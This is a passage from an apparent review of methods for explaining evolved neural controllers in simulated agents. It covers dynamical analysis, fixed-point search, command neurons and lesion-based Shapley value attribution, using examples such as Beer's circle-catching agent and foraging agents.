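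Candadai, Setzler and colleagues tried to separate them by replacing one agent with a "ghost" that replayed its movements from an earlier trial. In their main example, the two live partners had entropies of 0.7568 and 0.8763, but the remaining agent's entropy dropped to 0.4712 against a ghost. A deterministic agent that starts in the same state and gets the same input must repeat its behaviour, so the replay cannot have matched the original trial perfectly, and the ghost could not adjust to the mismatch.

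Iizuka and Ikegami, in *Adaptability and Diversity in Simulated Turn-taking Behaviour*, had used a similar test on agents with a more recognisable social behaviour. Their agents play a kind of tag in which each tries to get behind the other. Each controller is a recurrent network with ten hidden neurons, three memory neurons, and outputs that drive two motors and predict the partner's next position. The fitness score multiplies one agent's time behind its partner by the partner's time behind it, so a pair in which one agent always chases scores zero for turn-taking. Iizuka and Ikegami evolved the two players in separate populations of 15 to avoid agents that could take turns only with their own relatives.

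After several thousand generations, the pairs took turns. Early pairs followed regular, nearly periodic paths, and later ones moved irregularly, in a way Iizuka and Ikegami call chaotic. The researchers recorded one agent's path and let its partner play against the recording. An exact recording changed nothing. When they disturbed the recording slightly, regular turn-takers often coped, but a chaotic one drifted off course after a few hundred steps and never recovered.

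Changing the partner had a similar effect. When Iizuka and Ikegami paired agents from different generations, the new pairs generally performed below the level of about 0.6 that the original pairs had reached. An agent from generation 3,000 took turns well with its own partner. When it was paired with agents from generations 7,000, 8,000 and 10,000, its weights were unchanged, but it fell into a chase in which the two agents never swapped roles.

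Iizuka and Ikegami conclude that the neural structure of a single agent cannot explain the turn-taking, and their evidence supports this. They also attribute good turn-taking to the collaboration of timing and patterning rather than to neural structure. That contrast is too sharp, because without noise the two networks, the two bodies and the starting position determine the timing.

### What a simulator adds

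In a simulation, the body and the world are as open to inspection as the weights. Let x be the complete state of the simulation, including the states of any neurons with memory. The controller N turns it into an action u, and the simulator P turns the state and the action into the next state:

uₖ = N(xₖ₋₁)

xₖ = P(xₖ₋₁, uₖ)

Anyone who knows N, P and the starting state can compute the whole path by applying these two lines repeatedly. This is a good reply to the argument from coupling. The weights and the simulator together determine behaviour, even though the weights alone do not, and a researcher who has one usually has the other.

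The reply has two conditions. If the simulator uses random numbers, one needs those too, because they can affect whether a behaviour occurs at all. Some of Iizuka and Ikegami's later pairs took turns only when there was noise in their sensors, and without it one agent never got its turn. One also needs the exact starting state. Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained controllers for a simulated two-legged walker and changed its starting torso angle by 0.0005 degrees. After about 50 steps, the runs had clearly separated. On simpler tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart, two of the three training methods produced controllers that brought runs with slightly different starts back to the same path. With no controller acting, small differences neither grew nor shrank in any of the tasks, so the walker's sensitivity comes from the controller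 and the body together.

Even if an agent's behaviour is fully determined, it may not be possible to predict it without running the simulation. Bedau (1998), in *Philosophical Content and Method of Artificial Life*, calls a large-scale state of a system "weakly emergent" if it can be derived from the small-scale rules and the outside conditions, but only by simulation. Such a state can in principle be predicted with complete certainty. Nolfi's claim is most plausible when read in this sense, as a claim about how much work prediction takes.

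Some behaviour can be proved without simulation. The proof that an isolated neuron must settle, for example, covers every possible weight. Automatic tools can also prove some things about larger controllers. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, compare four such tools on 12 control problems. The tools compute a region that is certain to contain every path from a range of starting states. In one problem, a network with five layers of 20 neurons drives a car, and the car ahead suddenly slows down. All four tools proved, in under four seconds each, that the network's car would keep a safe distance for the next five seconds from any start in the range.

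These methods are still limited. None of the networks had more than a thousand neurons, and no tool could prove that a docking spacecraft would keep to its speed limit for 40 seconds, although simulations suggested that it would. The user also has to specify the property to prove, so the methods are little help to someone who doesn't yet know what the agent does.

There is also a limit in principle. In *The Reachability Problem for Neural-Network Control Systems*, Schilling and Zimmermann (2024) prove that no algorithm can decide, for every controller and world, whether the agent will ever reach a given set of states. In their construction, the world simply returns the controller's output as its next input. This output consists of a line number and two counters, and the network carries out one step of a simple program on each pass. Deciding whether the agent reaches the final state therefore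 means deciding whether the program ever stops, which no general method can do. The result applies only when the number of steps is unlimited. If an agent lives for 1,000 steps from a known start, one can run all 1,000 and check whether it reaches the given states.

### One agent and a population

For a single agent in a fixed world, the argument from coupling is a weak reason to neglect the weights. All controllers in an evolutionary run typically get the same body and world. If two agents start in the same state, draw the same random numbers and behave differently, the difference must lie in their controllers. The argument is still right that an explanation has to mention the body and the world, and that it may not hold for other bodies or worlds. For example, Nolfi's four responses explain the agent's behaviour towards the cylinder only when combined with the fact that the cylinder is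 round.

In a population, an agent's path also depends on the weights of the agents around it, so its own weights and the fixed part of the simulator are not enough to determine it. In a swarm of 100 agents, each with its own version of Giardini and colleagues' controller, one agent's path can depend on 11,300 numbers. All of these numbers, together with the simulator, determine what the population does, but one member's behaviour can't be read from its weights alone. Under evolution, an agent's neighbours also change from one generation to the next. The proof tools don't yet help with this, because each of the 12 problems has only one machine controlled by a network.

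Some behaviours, such as turn-taking and flocking, require more than one agent. Bedau's example is Boids, Craig Reynolds's simulation of a flock, in which each bird keeps its distance from its neighbours, matches their speed and direction, and steers towards their centre. The flock splits when it meets a column and joins up again behind it, although the rules apply only to individual birds. Each bird's policy is fully known and easy to state, but Bedau still holds that, in general, the only way to find out what such rules produce is to try them.

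An agent's policy does not change with its partner, but its behaviour can, to varying degrees. When Iizuka and Ikegami's turn-taking agents met new partners, the regular ones kept their old pattern of movement, even when this ended the turn-taking, while the chaotic ones lost theirs and adapted. It is reasonable to look in an agent's weights for a pattern it keeps with new partners, but explaining one that disappears also requires the original partner's weights.

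## Explaining a controller as a dynamical system

Dynamical analysis explains an agent's path by working out where its controller's state is heading at each moment.

### States, attractors and lag

The state space of a system has one axis for each of its variables, so a single point gives the system's complete state at one instant. The controller's equation assigns each point an arrow that gives the direction and speed of change there. An equilibrium, or fixed point, is a point where the arrow has zero length. It is stable if the system returns to it after any small push, and it is a saddle if the system returns after pushes in some directions but moves away after pushes in others. An attractor is a set of states on which nearby paths converge. Stable equilibria are attractors, and so are stable limit cycles, which are closed loops that the system travels round repeatedly. The part of a path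 before the attractor is called a transient.

An agent may never reach its controller's attractors, because its sensor readings keep changing and every change alters how the network's state moves. Researchers can instead hold the readings fixed, find where the network would settle, and repeat the calculation for other readings. This gives a chart of where the network is heading in each situation. They then compare the chart with the network's actual state, which lags behind the charted states.

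The lag can be large enough that a neuron's state and its equilibrium have opposite signs. Suppose a CTRNN neuron with a time constant of 10 starts at 0, and a steady input sets its equilibrium at 2. After 5 units of time, its state has reached only 0.79. If the input then flips to −2, the equilibrium immediately becomes −2, but the state stays positive for another 3.3 units.

### Two robots in an arena

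Some small networks can be explained with simpler methods. *Analysing Recurrent Dynamical Networks Evolved for Robot Control* (Husbands, Harvey and Cliff, 1993) explains two networks that steer a simulated robot with two driven wheels, four whiskers and two bumpers. The robot starts near the wall of a round arena, and its fitness score increases with the time it spends near the centre.

The neurons in these networks are simpler than those of a CTRNN. Each one adds up its excitatory inputs and a random number between −0.1 and 0.1, halves the total, and limits the result to between 0 and 1. Separate "veto" links can silence a neuron. In nearly all the successful networks, Husbands and his colleagues found at least one neuron with three or more excitatory loops back to itself, either directly or through other neurons. With three loops, the neuron's output grows by a factor of 3 × 0.5 = 1.5 in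 each cycle, so an output of 0.1 caused by noise reaches the maximum of 1 within six cycles and stays there. With one loop, the factor is 0.5 and the activity dies away. They called these neurons generator units because they supply a constant signal without any input from the sensors.

One network from about the twentieth generation had 14 neurons. The team removed those with no outgoing links and those whose recorded activity played no part in the behaviour, and could then trace the signals through the rest. Neuron 12 is a generator and runs the right motor at full speed. Its signal is halved on the way to the left motor, which runs at half speed, so the robot drives in a wide circle. If the back bumper or the front right whisker touches the wall, a chain of neurons puts the left motor into full reverse, and neuron 9 vetoes neuron 12, which stops the right motor. The robot turns sharply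 away, the sensor signal stops and the robot starts circling again.

Fifty generations later, the best robot followed a wider path and scored higher. Neuron 12 was no longer a generator. It received signals of about 1.0, 0.25 and 0.1. Half their total, about 0.67, is almost exactly the level at which the right motor switches between half and full speed, so the neuron's own noise kept switching the motor between the two. The robot drove straight while both motors ran at half speed and circled while the right one ran at full speed. Someone who saw only the wiring diagram would probably have missed this, because it depends on the size of the noise and the motor's threshold.

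### From movements to connections

Following signals by hand works less well in a CTRNN whose neurons all influence each other and change at different speeds. Beer's disc, which catches circles and avoids diamonds, has such a controller. Its seven sensory neurons feed five interneurons, which connect to one another and to two motor neurons. The left and right halves of the network are mirror images. Beer analysed the best agent from 14 evolutionary runs. It scored 99.83% on the 24 starting positions used in evolution and 97.08% on 10,000 random ones.

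The agent first centres any object in its view and then scans back and forth across it. The scans shrink as a circle approaches, whereas a diamond sets off a large movement away. To find out which feature matters, Beer dropped other shapes towards it, including ellipses, wedges and blends of circle and diamond. The agent caught objects narrower than about 33 units and avoided most wider ones, whatever their shape. The circle is 30 units wide and the diamond 42.4, so the agent tells them apart mainly by width. Oddly, it also caught many objects about 40 units wide, a size it never met during evolution.

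The complete system has 16 variables: 14 neuron states and the object's horizontal and vertical position relative to the agent. Beer plotted the 24 paths in three of them, the two positions and the output of interneuron 9. The paths form two bundles, one for objects that start on the left and one for those that start on the right. The bundles wind round each other as the agent scans. With a circle, they cross three times, then merge at the midline instead of crossing a fourth time, and the agent catches the object. With a wider object, every crossing comes earlier, so the bundles separate instead of merging at the midline. At a width of about 40, however, they merge at the third crossing, which explains the odd catches.

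If this was right, even wider objects should produce mergers at the second crossing and then at the first. Beer tried diamonds up to 100 units wide and found both, one at widths between about 47.7 and 54.5 and the other from about 59 upwards. The prediction was based on the shape of the paths alone, without reference to the weights.

To explain the paths, Beer held an object still at one point in the agent's view and calculated where the network would settle. With a fixed input, this network's only attractors were equilibria. Each equilibrium sets the activity of the two motor neurons and therefore the agent's horizontal velocity. Beer repeated the calculation across the field of view to map the steady-state velocity for each shape. In some regions of the map the agent would move to centre the object, in others it would move away, and in a third kind, directly above the agent, it would stay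 still. At some points the network had several stable equilibria, so the agent's velocity there also depended on the network's earlier state.

In a real trial, the object always falls, so the complete system has no equilibrium and the agent makes every catch during a transient. The map still explains most of the movement once one accounts for the lag in the neurons' response. A circle passes mainly through centring regions, but the lag makes the agent repeatedly overshoot the midline and turn back, which produces the scans. Eventually the circle enters a still region near the midline and the agent stops beneath it. A diamond has larger avoidance regions that reach higher up, and they push the agent away before it can stop. When Beer shortened the interneurons' time constants, which reduces the lag, the agent's performance dropped sharply.

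The map alone cannot explain the agent's mistakes. Beer compared four trials: a caught circle, an avoided diamond, a circle avoided by mistake and a diamond caught by mistake. In all four, the object entered a still region, where the network was heading for an equilibrium with zero speed. The network reached that equilibrium in the two trials that ended in a catch. In the other two, the object left the region first. The outcome depended on the neurons' states on entry and the object's route through the region.

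The remaining step is to find which connections give the map its shape. Beer first set aside interneuron 10, which is hard to activate and inhibits itself. Removing it barely changed the score for diamonds, from 99.38% to 99.18%, but lowered the score for circles from 95.08% to 88.77%, so his account of the other four interneurons is slightly incomplete for circles.

The still region comes from the sensory connections. When an object covers the central five rays or all seven, inhibition from the sensory neurons outweighs excitation and turns off the four interneurons. The two motors then push equally hard and the agent stops. The points with several equilibria come from mutual inhibition among the interneurons, mainly between 8 and 12. Either of these two can stay active and keep the other off. As a check, Beer calculated the velocity map that each of the four interneurons would produce alone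 and added the maps. The sum closely matched the map for the whole network.

These connections also explain how the scanning ends. Interneuron 9 drives the scans from left to right. In the early scans, it stays active until sensory neurons 5, 6 and 7 inhibit it. In the last scan, interneuron 12 becomes active as the circle nears the midline. It inhibits interneuron 9 and pushes the motors the opposite way, so the agent stops under the circle. Beer predicted that the agent would overshoot if he cut the connection from 12 to 9 just as the circle entered the still region. When he cut it for that moment only, the agent went past the circles and avoided them, much as it avoids diamonds but one scan later.

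This result is strong evidence for the explanation, which predicted the effect of one connection at one moment. Cutting the connection permanently would have been harder to interpret, because interneuron 12 is also active earlier in the fall.

### Walking circuits in bulk

Beer's article takes 35 pages to analyse one agent, which raises the question of whether a population could be studied this way. Beer, Chiel and Gallagher had already done so for a simpler behaviour in *Evolution and Analysis of Model CPGs for Walking* (1999). They evolved large populations of central pattern generators (CPGs), circuits that produce rhythms such as the one for walking. Each circuit had three, four or five neurons. Connections and other parameters varied a great deal among good walkers.

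The circuits had much more in common when the three researchers described them by their dynamics. They divided each circuit into dynamical modules, which are sets of neurons that switch together from one nearly steady state to another while the signals from the rest of the circuit stay almost constant. When one module switches, its new output makes the current state of another module unstable, so that module switches too. The chain eventually returns to the first module, completing one cycle of the walking rhythm. The researchers could break down all ten of the best circuits of each size this way, and they used a short combinatorial calculation to list the possible arrangements of modules.

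A circuit's arrangement of modules is thus a more useful basis for comparison than its weights. The three researchers attribute the variety to degeneracy in the mappings from parameters to dynamics, dynamics to behaviour, and behaviour to fitness. They also had to analyse the mechanics of the model body before they could relate neural activity to walking. It is doubtful that the approach extends to bigger circuits, because they concluded that, unless some other constraint applies, there is no compelling reason to expect circuits to divide into functional parts as the number of neurons grows.

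### Would another agent work the same way?

Beer acknowledged that nobody had yet done a comparable population study for the disc that catches circles. He defended the work on a single agent as a necessary first step and compared his model to the frictionless planes that helped physicists find the laws of motion. He also pointed out that one need not understand all 16 dimensions, because the agent visits only a tiny part of the state space.

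Fitzpatrick's *Anatomy of a Martian Iguana* provides a partial test. He evolved his own agents, based on an earlier description of Beer's design, and analysed one of them. He judged a direct mathematical analysis of five interconnected neurons too hard and relied mainly on experiments. In one, a single sensor ray received the input for a diamond while the other six received the input for a circle. Only two of the seven sensors had much effect on the agent's choice. Their active periods were separated by a gap for a circle and overlapped for a diamond. By changing the gap artificially, Fitzpatrick could move the agent's behaviour anywhere between full attraction and full avoidance.

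Every agent that Fitzpatrick evolved for this task used width, as Beer's did, but the time course differed. Beer swapped the circle for a diamond, or the reverse, at various moments during the fall, and the time of the swap affected his agent's final response until the behaviour was nearly complete. Fitzpatrick's agent had a limited sensitive period, after which a swap made no difference. He also briefly perturbed each interneuron at different times. The outcome could be reversed only by perturbing one of two interneurons, and only during that same period. The two agents may differ because evolution found different solutions, but their bodies also differed, with Fitzpatrick's rays spread over 60 degrees and Beer's over 30.

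Agents varied even more on a harder task. In *May We Have Your Attention*, Goldenberg, Garcowski and Beer evolved agents to catch two falling objects, one after the other. Their best agent caught both in 99% of random trials, but in only 20% of those in which the faster object overtook the slower one while the agent could not see both. Only about one trial in a thousand is of this kind, so the weakness hardly affected the agent's score. Another agent, with four interneurons instead of ten, caught both objects in 92% of all trials and in 89% of the rare ones. The team had to sort out the different kinds of trial before it could begin a dynamical analysis. An explanation of how one agent handles common trials may therefore be wrong for rare trials and for other agents.

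### Does the agent represent circles?

Beer found no neuron that stood for "circle" or "width", which an analyst could have labelled and used to read the rest of the network. He also found no combination of neurons that stood for width. The interneurons are active several times in each trial, with circles and diamonds alike, and the effect of their activity depends on the moment. He concluded that the activity is better understood by how it shapes movement and later sensitivity than as a code for features of the object. Beer also argued that any system whose internal state changes slowly enough will behave in ways that do not simply follow the current stimulus. Such behaviour therefore does not by itself show that the system has an internal representation, though people often infer one from it.

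Fitzpatrick reached the same conclusion about his own agent. Every interneuron's activity was correlated with the object's width, so the correlations were useless for finding a cause. In another of his agents, one neuron went high for diamonds and low for circles. He did not count this as proof of a representation, because an observer's ability to read a neuron does not show that anything inside the agent uses it as a sign. But the neuron's existence does show that the absence of a "diamond neuron" in Beer's agent is not a general fact about the task.

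The philosopher Andy Clark accepted Beer's analysis but doubted that its style would suit more complex agents. People sometimes know they are making a mistake while they make it. His paper *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action* gives the example of someone who reads a "Do Not Flush" sign, understands it and flushes anyway. A child playing the circle game could likewise move the wrong way and know it at once. Clark argued that an explanation of such cases has to separate the agent's judgment from everything else that drives its behaviour. Beer's plots do not make this separation because they treat a neuron, the body and the falling object alike. Clark also objected to treating a decision as an irreversible commitment, since people often make firm decisions and later change them.

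Clark and Beer disagree less than it may appear. Clark did not claim that the disc has representations, and Beer was willing to use the word wherever someone could reliably identify internal states that stand for goals or objects. The disc can express a judgement only by moving, so its judgement and action cannot be separated. Clark's objection therefore does not undermine the explanation of this agent, but it is a good reason not to assume that larger controllers will also lack neurons with a stable meaning.

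### Finding fixed points in larger networks

Beer could map his agent's equilibria because an object's shape and two coordinates determine everything that the agent senses. With hundreds of neurons and richer senses, a full map is out of reach. Sussillo and Barak proposed a numerical search in 2013, which *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) describes. For a network that updates in steps, the search looks for states h that make the following quantity as small as possible:

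q(h) = ½ ‖F(h, x) − h‖²

Here x is an input held fixed, and F(h, x) is the state one step later. If q is zero, the next state is the same as the present one, so h is a fixed point. If q is small but not zero, the state changes only slowly there. The program starts from many different states and adjusts each one until it can reduce q no further.

The program then calculates the Jacobian at each point it has found, a table showing how much a small change in one neuron alters another a step later, for each pair of neurons. The table's eigenvalues are the factors by which small disturbances grow or shrink at each step. A disturbance halves at every step in a direction with an eigenvalue of 0.5 and doubles in a direction with an eigenvalue of 2. A fixed point is stable if all the eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, and it is a saddle if some are smaller and some larger.

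Researchers have used the search on networks that store bits, produce sine waves or make decisions that depend on context. A network that remembers three bits can do so with eight stable fixed points, one for each combination. According to *The Forward-Backward Disconnect*, networks trained on the same task have very different weights but share the same arrangement of fixed points, though *Charting and navigating the space of solutions for recurrent neural networks* reports exceptions. These tasks lack a closed loop, since the network's output does not affect its next input.

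Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023), in *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, looked for fixed points in agents that do have one. They used reinforcement learning to train simulated insects to find the source of a smell in shifting wind. Each agent's recurrent network has 64 neurons and receives only the local odour and wind. They trained 14 agents and analysed the best five. While an agent keeps meeting the odour, it moves quickly towards the source. Shortly after losing the plume, it makes large movements across the wind, and if it finds nothing for about a second, it starts to spiral or weave.

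Singh and colleagues found no fixed points. In four of the five agents, the neural state went round an approximate loop while the agent was lost and moved through a funnel-shaped region while it was tracking the plume. They concluded that methods based on fixed points do not apply to such shapes. They could still use the Jacobian, which they calculated along the agent's path, converting each stable eigenvalue λ into a memory time of 1/|ln|λ|| steps. An eigenvalue of 0.92 gives about 12 steps, or half a second. Most of the memory times were no longer than this, although the longest in one agent was 116 steps. The memory times show how long traces of a smell can last in the network, but they do not identify the connections responsible for the spiral.

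More recent work treats the network and its world as one system, as Beer did. *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments* (2025) argues that an agent's recorded path may not reveal whether its network drives the behaviour or reacts to patterns in the world. *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that solve the same maze or video-game level several times in a row, returning to the start after each run but keeping their memory. In the mazes, an agent sees only the nine squares around it. Once an agent had found a good route, its neural state settled into a closed loop that repeated with every run. This happened with three types of recurrent network, and with both evolution and reinforcement learning.

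The loops arise partly from the set-up. An agent that repeats a route receives the same series of inputs each time, and a network in which disturbances die away will settle into a rhythm when its input is rhythmic. Li and colleagues offer a similar explanation but argue that the restarts are not enough to produce the loops. They counted a loop only if it generated the actions that produce its own inputs, and they found such loops only in trained networks. When they disturbed the agent's position or its neural state, the system soon returned to the loop, whereas in untrained networks small disturbances grew.

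Li and colleagues also tested whether the neural state causes the route. They identified the directions in state space along which the state varied most closely with the route's shape. They then set an agent's state along those directions to the values for the best route and randomised the rest. The agent typically settled on the best route after about 50 steps instead of 250. When they randomised the state only along those directions and kept the rest, the advantage disappeared. An experimenter can therefore change such an agent's behaviour by setting its neural state, without changing any weights or knowing which ones maintain the loop. These results apply to tasks that restart. Li and colleagues suggest that agents in tasks without restarts may settle at fixed points or behave chaotically instead, but they have not tested this.

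## Finding what each neuron contributes by damaging the network

Beer cut a connection in his agent to test an explanation he already had. Researchers can also damage a network before they have an explanation, to find out which parts the behaviour depends on. A lesion is the deliberate removal or disturbance of a neuron or connection. In a simulation, lesions are exact and reversible, and researchers can test thousands of them on the same agent.

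### Command neurons in foraging agents

Aharonov-Barki, Beker and Ruppin (1999), in *Emergence of Memory-Driven Command Neurons in Evolved Artificial Agents*, evolved agents that forage on a walled grid of 30 by 30 cells. The grid contains 250 poison items placed at random and 30 food items placed only in a 10-by-10 zone in the south-west corner. An agent lives for 150 steps, and its fitness is the number of food items it eats minus the number of poison items, all divided by 30. It senses only its own cell and three cells ahead, and it cannot tell food from poison until it stands on the item.

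Each controller has 15 to 50 neurons. Five or seven of them carry sensor readings, four drive the motors, and the rest are interneurons. The motor neurons and interneurons all connect to one another, and each is either active (1) or silent (0) at every step.

Successful agents alternated between exploring and grazing. An exploring agent moves in straight lines and ignores items to its side, while a grazing agent turns to inspect those items and stays in a small area. To find out what controls the switch, the team clamped neurons, holding a neuron's output at a fixed value whatever its inputs. Clamping one particular neuron was enough to control the behaviour. The agent explored wherever it was when this neuron was clamped to active, and grazed when it was clamped to silent. Biologists call such a cell a command neuron and have found examples in crayfish, lobsters and sea slugs. The table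 gives averages over 2,000 lives for two agents, only one of which had a sensor for its position on the grid.

| Agent | Command neuron | Steps to reach food zone | Steps to return after leaving it | Turns towards items at its side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No position sensor | Normal | 55.7 | 24.2 | 22.5% |
| No position sensor | Held active | 53.5 | 93.7 | 17.1% |
| No position sensor | Held silent | 113.8 | 15.2 | 30.1% |
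| Position sensor | Normal | 45.4 | 13.5 | 23.0% |
| Position sensor | Held active | 44.0 | 53.5 | 4.9% |
| Position sensor | Held silent | 105.2 | 12.5 | 37.7% |

After clamping had identified the command neuron as the switch, recordings showed what turns it on and off. In agents with a position sensor, the neuron was silent in and around the south-west corner. When the team moved the food elsewhere, the neuron remained silent in the same area, and the agents scored almost nothing. In agents without the sensor, the neuron was also silent mainly in the food zone, but the silent region moved with the food. Plotting the neuron's activity against the time since the last meal explained why. Eating strongly inhibits the neuron. Noisy input from the rest of the network eventually pushes it over its threshold, and its connection to itself then keeps it active. The silence lasted 4.74 steps on average,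 so an agent continues grazing as long as it keeps finding food.

To test this account, Aharonov-Barki and colleagues replaced the neuron with a random switch. The switch turned off after each meal and turned back on with one probability if the agent sensed a wall and another if it did not. With the best pair of probabilities, the agent's fitness was 0.39, compared with 0.42 for the best evolved agent, so the account describes most of what the neuron does.

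Not every agent had such a neuron. When the food zone was in the middle of the grid, agents still switched between apparently different kinds of behaviour, but no single neuron was responsible.

### What single lesions miss

The team also clamped each interneuron of one agent, in turn, to its average activity. Only clamping the command neuron made a significant difference to fitness. The agent can do without the normal activity of any one of the other interneurons but not of all of them, because their combined activity supplies the noise that turns the command neuron back on.

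Suppose an agent has three neurons, A, B and C, and can score 100 points. It scores 60 points if either A or B is intact, and having both adds nothing. C adds 40 points, but only if A or B is intact. Lesioning A alone doesn't lower the score, because B is still intact, and the same is true in reverse. Lesioning C alone lowers the score by 40. Single lesions therefore give contributions of 0, 0 and 40, which leaves 60 points unexplained. They also make C look like the only neuron that matters, although C adds nothing without A or B.

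In *Who Does What?*, Aharonov-Barki, Meilijson and Ruppin built a ten-neuron network by hand with this kind of redundancy. Lesioning one neuron at a time did not reveal the importance of three redundant neurons. Recording was also misleading, because another neuron's activity correlated with performance but did not affect it.

Their remedy, later called functional contribution analysis, was to lesion several neurons at once and look for numbers that predict the results. Let mᵢ be 1 if neuron i is intact and 0 if it is lesioned. The method looks for a contribution cᵢ for each neuron, and a single curve f, such that

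predicted performance = f(m₁c₁ + m₂c₂ + … + mₙcₙ)

comes as close as possible to the measured performance. The curve can have any smooth shape that never falls as the sum rises. The program starts with random contributions and fits the curve to them. It then holds the curve fixed while it adjusts the contributions, and repeats both steps until the error stops shrinking.

For the hand-built network, 64 of the 1,024 possible lesion sets were enough to predict performance, with a correlation of 0.9978 between predicted and actual performance on a test with 230 sets. On three of the evolved foraging controllers, the correlation was between 0.992 and 0.9999. The contributions also agreed with what the team already knew. The command neuron had a high value in all three controllers. The motor neurons' effects on the rest of the network had values near zero in the agent with a position sensor, but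 high values in two agents whose memory relied on feedback from the motor neurons.

Aharonov-Barki, Segev and colleagues (2003), in *Localization of Function via Lesion Analysis*, concluded that analysing even simple neuronal systems requires lesioning several elements at once. One number per neuron gave good predictions only for fairly simple controllers. Ruppin (2001), in *Evolutionary Autonomous Agents*, reported that more complex controllers also needed separate contributions for certain groups of neurons.

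The three-neuron agent shows why. A and C together score 100 while A and B together score 60, so C's contribution would have to be larger than B's. But B alone scores 60 while C alone scores 0, so B's would have to be larger than C's. No choice of contributions and curve can produce all four scores.

### Dividing the credit

Keinan, Sandbank and colleagues (2004), in *Fair Attribution of Functional Contribution in Artificial and Biological Networks*, replaced the fitted contributions with the Shapley value from game theory. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 for dividing a team's winnings among its players. In their method, called multi-perturbation Shapley value analysis, the players are neurons or connections and the winnings are the agent's score.

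Imagine that every neuron starts out lesioned and the experimenter restores them one at a time. Each neuron gets credit for the rise in score when it comes back. Since the credit depends on the order, one averages over all possible orders. Three neurons have six:

| Order of restoring | Credit to A | Credit to B | Credit to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 60 | 0 | 40 |
| A, C, B | 60 | 0 | 40 |
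| B, A, C | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 60 | 40 |
| C, A, B | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Average | 36.7 | 36.7 | 26.7 |

In the last two orders, C earns nothing when it returns, and the neuron restored next gets the credit for all 100 points. The averages add up to 100, apart from rounding, and A and B now rank above C. In general, for n neurons, the Shapley value of neuron i is

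φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_R [v(Sᵢ(R) ∪ {i}) − v(Sᵢ(R))]

where R runs through all n! orders, Sᵢ(R) is the set of neurons restored before i in the order R, and v(S) is the agent's score when only the neurons in S are intact. The formula assumes a score of zero when everything is lesioned. If the score is not zero, the values add up to the difference between the intact score and that one.

Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues (2025), in *Who Does What in Deep Learning?*, give four axioms for the Shapley value, and no other way of dividing the score satisfies them all:

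- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole score.
- Symmetry: two neurons that make the same difference to every group of other neurons get equal shares.
- Null player: a neuron that never makes a difference gets zero.
- Additivity: if the score is the sum of two scores, a neuron's share of the total is the sum of its shares of the two.

"Fair" in the title of the 2004 paper means only that the division meets these conditions, not that the Shapley value is the right number for every purpose. For example, someone who wants to shrink the three-neuron controller without losing performance needs to know that A is dispensable while B is intact. The single lesion shows this, but it cannot be inferred from the Shapley value of 36.7.

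### Avoiding most of the lesions

A network with n elements has 2ⁿ possible lesion sets. Ten neurons give 1,024 sets, few enough to test them all, but a hundred connections give about 1.3 × 10³⁰. *Axiomatic scalable neurocontroller analysis via the Shapley value* (2006) therefore introduces versions of the method for larger networks and applies them to foraging controllers with up to 100 elements.

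The experimenter can save work by drawing some orders at random, restoring the elements one by one in each order, and averaging the credit each element receives. Each order takes about as many tests as there are elements, and the average approaches the true Shapley value as the sample grows.

Another way is to test some combinations of lesions and predict the results of the rest. Kaufman, Keinan and colleagues (2005) did this with published data on real *C. elegans* worms in *Quantitative Analysis of Genetic and Neuronal Multi-Perturbation Experiments*. Biologists had used a laser to destroy various combinations of eight pairs of sensory neurons, then tested how well the worms moved towards different chemicals. The data covered 31 of the 256 possible combinations. A statistical model trained on these data explained between 65% and 80% of the variation in results left out of its training,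 depending on the chemical, and its predictions were used to fill in the missing scores.

Kaufman and colleagues argue that the Shapley values are more accurate than the individual predictions, because averaging many predictions tends to cancel their errors. This holds only if the errors are not biased in one direction. A model trained mostly on examples of light damage might consistently overestimate how well a heavily damaged network performs, and averaging would not remove that error.

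The same scores can measure how two elements interact. The interaction between i and j is the Shapley value of the pair treated as a single element, restored or lesioned together, minus the value of i when j is permanently lesioned and minus the value of j when i is permanently lesioned. For A and B in the example, this gives 80 − 80 − 80 = −80, and the negative result means that they are redundant. For A and C, it gives 70 − 30 − 20 = 20, so these two achieve more together than their separate values add up to.

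### An agent that counts to seven

Saggie-Wexler, Keinan and Ruppin, in *Neural Processing of Counting in Evolved Spiking and McCulloch-Pitts Agents*, used the method to find the mechanism an agent uses to count. They made the foraging task harder by requiring the agent to stand still on food for an exact number of steps before eating. The sensor readings do not change during the wait, so the agent has to count the steps. Its controller has ten neurons with 100 connections among them.

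Some controllers had the usual binary neurons, whose activity depends only on their current input. Others had spiking neurons, which add part of their previous voltage to each new input, fire when the total passes a threshold and then reset to zero. Evolution succeeded more often with spiking neurons. For a wait of four steps, 12 of 30 runs with spiking neurons produced a successful agent, compared with 6 of 30 with binary neurons.

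The team tested all 1,024 sets of lesioned neurons and measured how evenly contributions were spread across the neurons. Longer waits involved more neurons in both spiking and binary networks, but the spiking networks relied on fewer. With a constant input, a binary network needs a different pattern of activity at each step of the wait, because a repeated pattern would lead to the same next pattern as before and the network would loop. A spiking network can repeat a pattern without looping because its voltages keep changing.

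For one spiking agent that waits seven steps, the team sampled lesions of the 100 connections. They applied the lesions only while the agent stood on food, so the rest of its foraging was unaffected, and measured how often it ate when it reached food. The connections with significant contributions linked just four neurons to one another and to the food sensors. Recordings from these neurons showed how the agent counts the steps. Food excites neuron 4, which controls the mouth, and neuron 4 excites neuron 7. Neuron 7 keeps 43% of its voltage at each step. If such a neuron started at zero and received a steady input of 0.03, its voltage would be 0.030, 0.043, 0.048 and 0.051, passing the threshold of 0.05 on the fourth step. In the agent, neuron 7 builds up voltage from the third step and fires on the sixth. This silences neuron 4 on the seventh, the agent closes its mouth and eats, and the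 forward motor switches on.

This group would have been hard to pick out of the 100 weights. The contributions reduced the network to a size at which the recordings could be understood, but the contributions alone would not have explained the counting.

### A harmful connection in Space Invaders

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, compared single and multiple lesions in a controller for the arcade game Space Invaders. The evolved network had 19 neurons and 51 connections. It scored 337 on average, against 148 for random play and 1,652 for a human.

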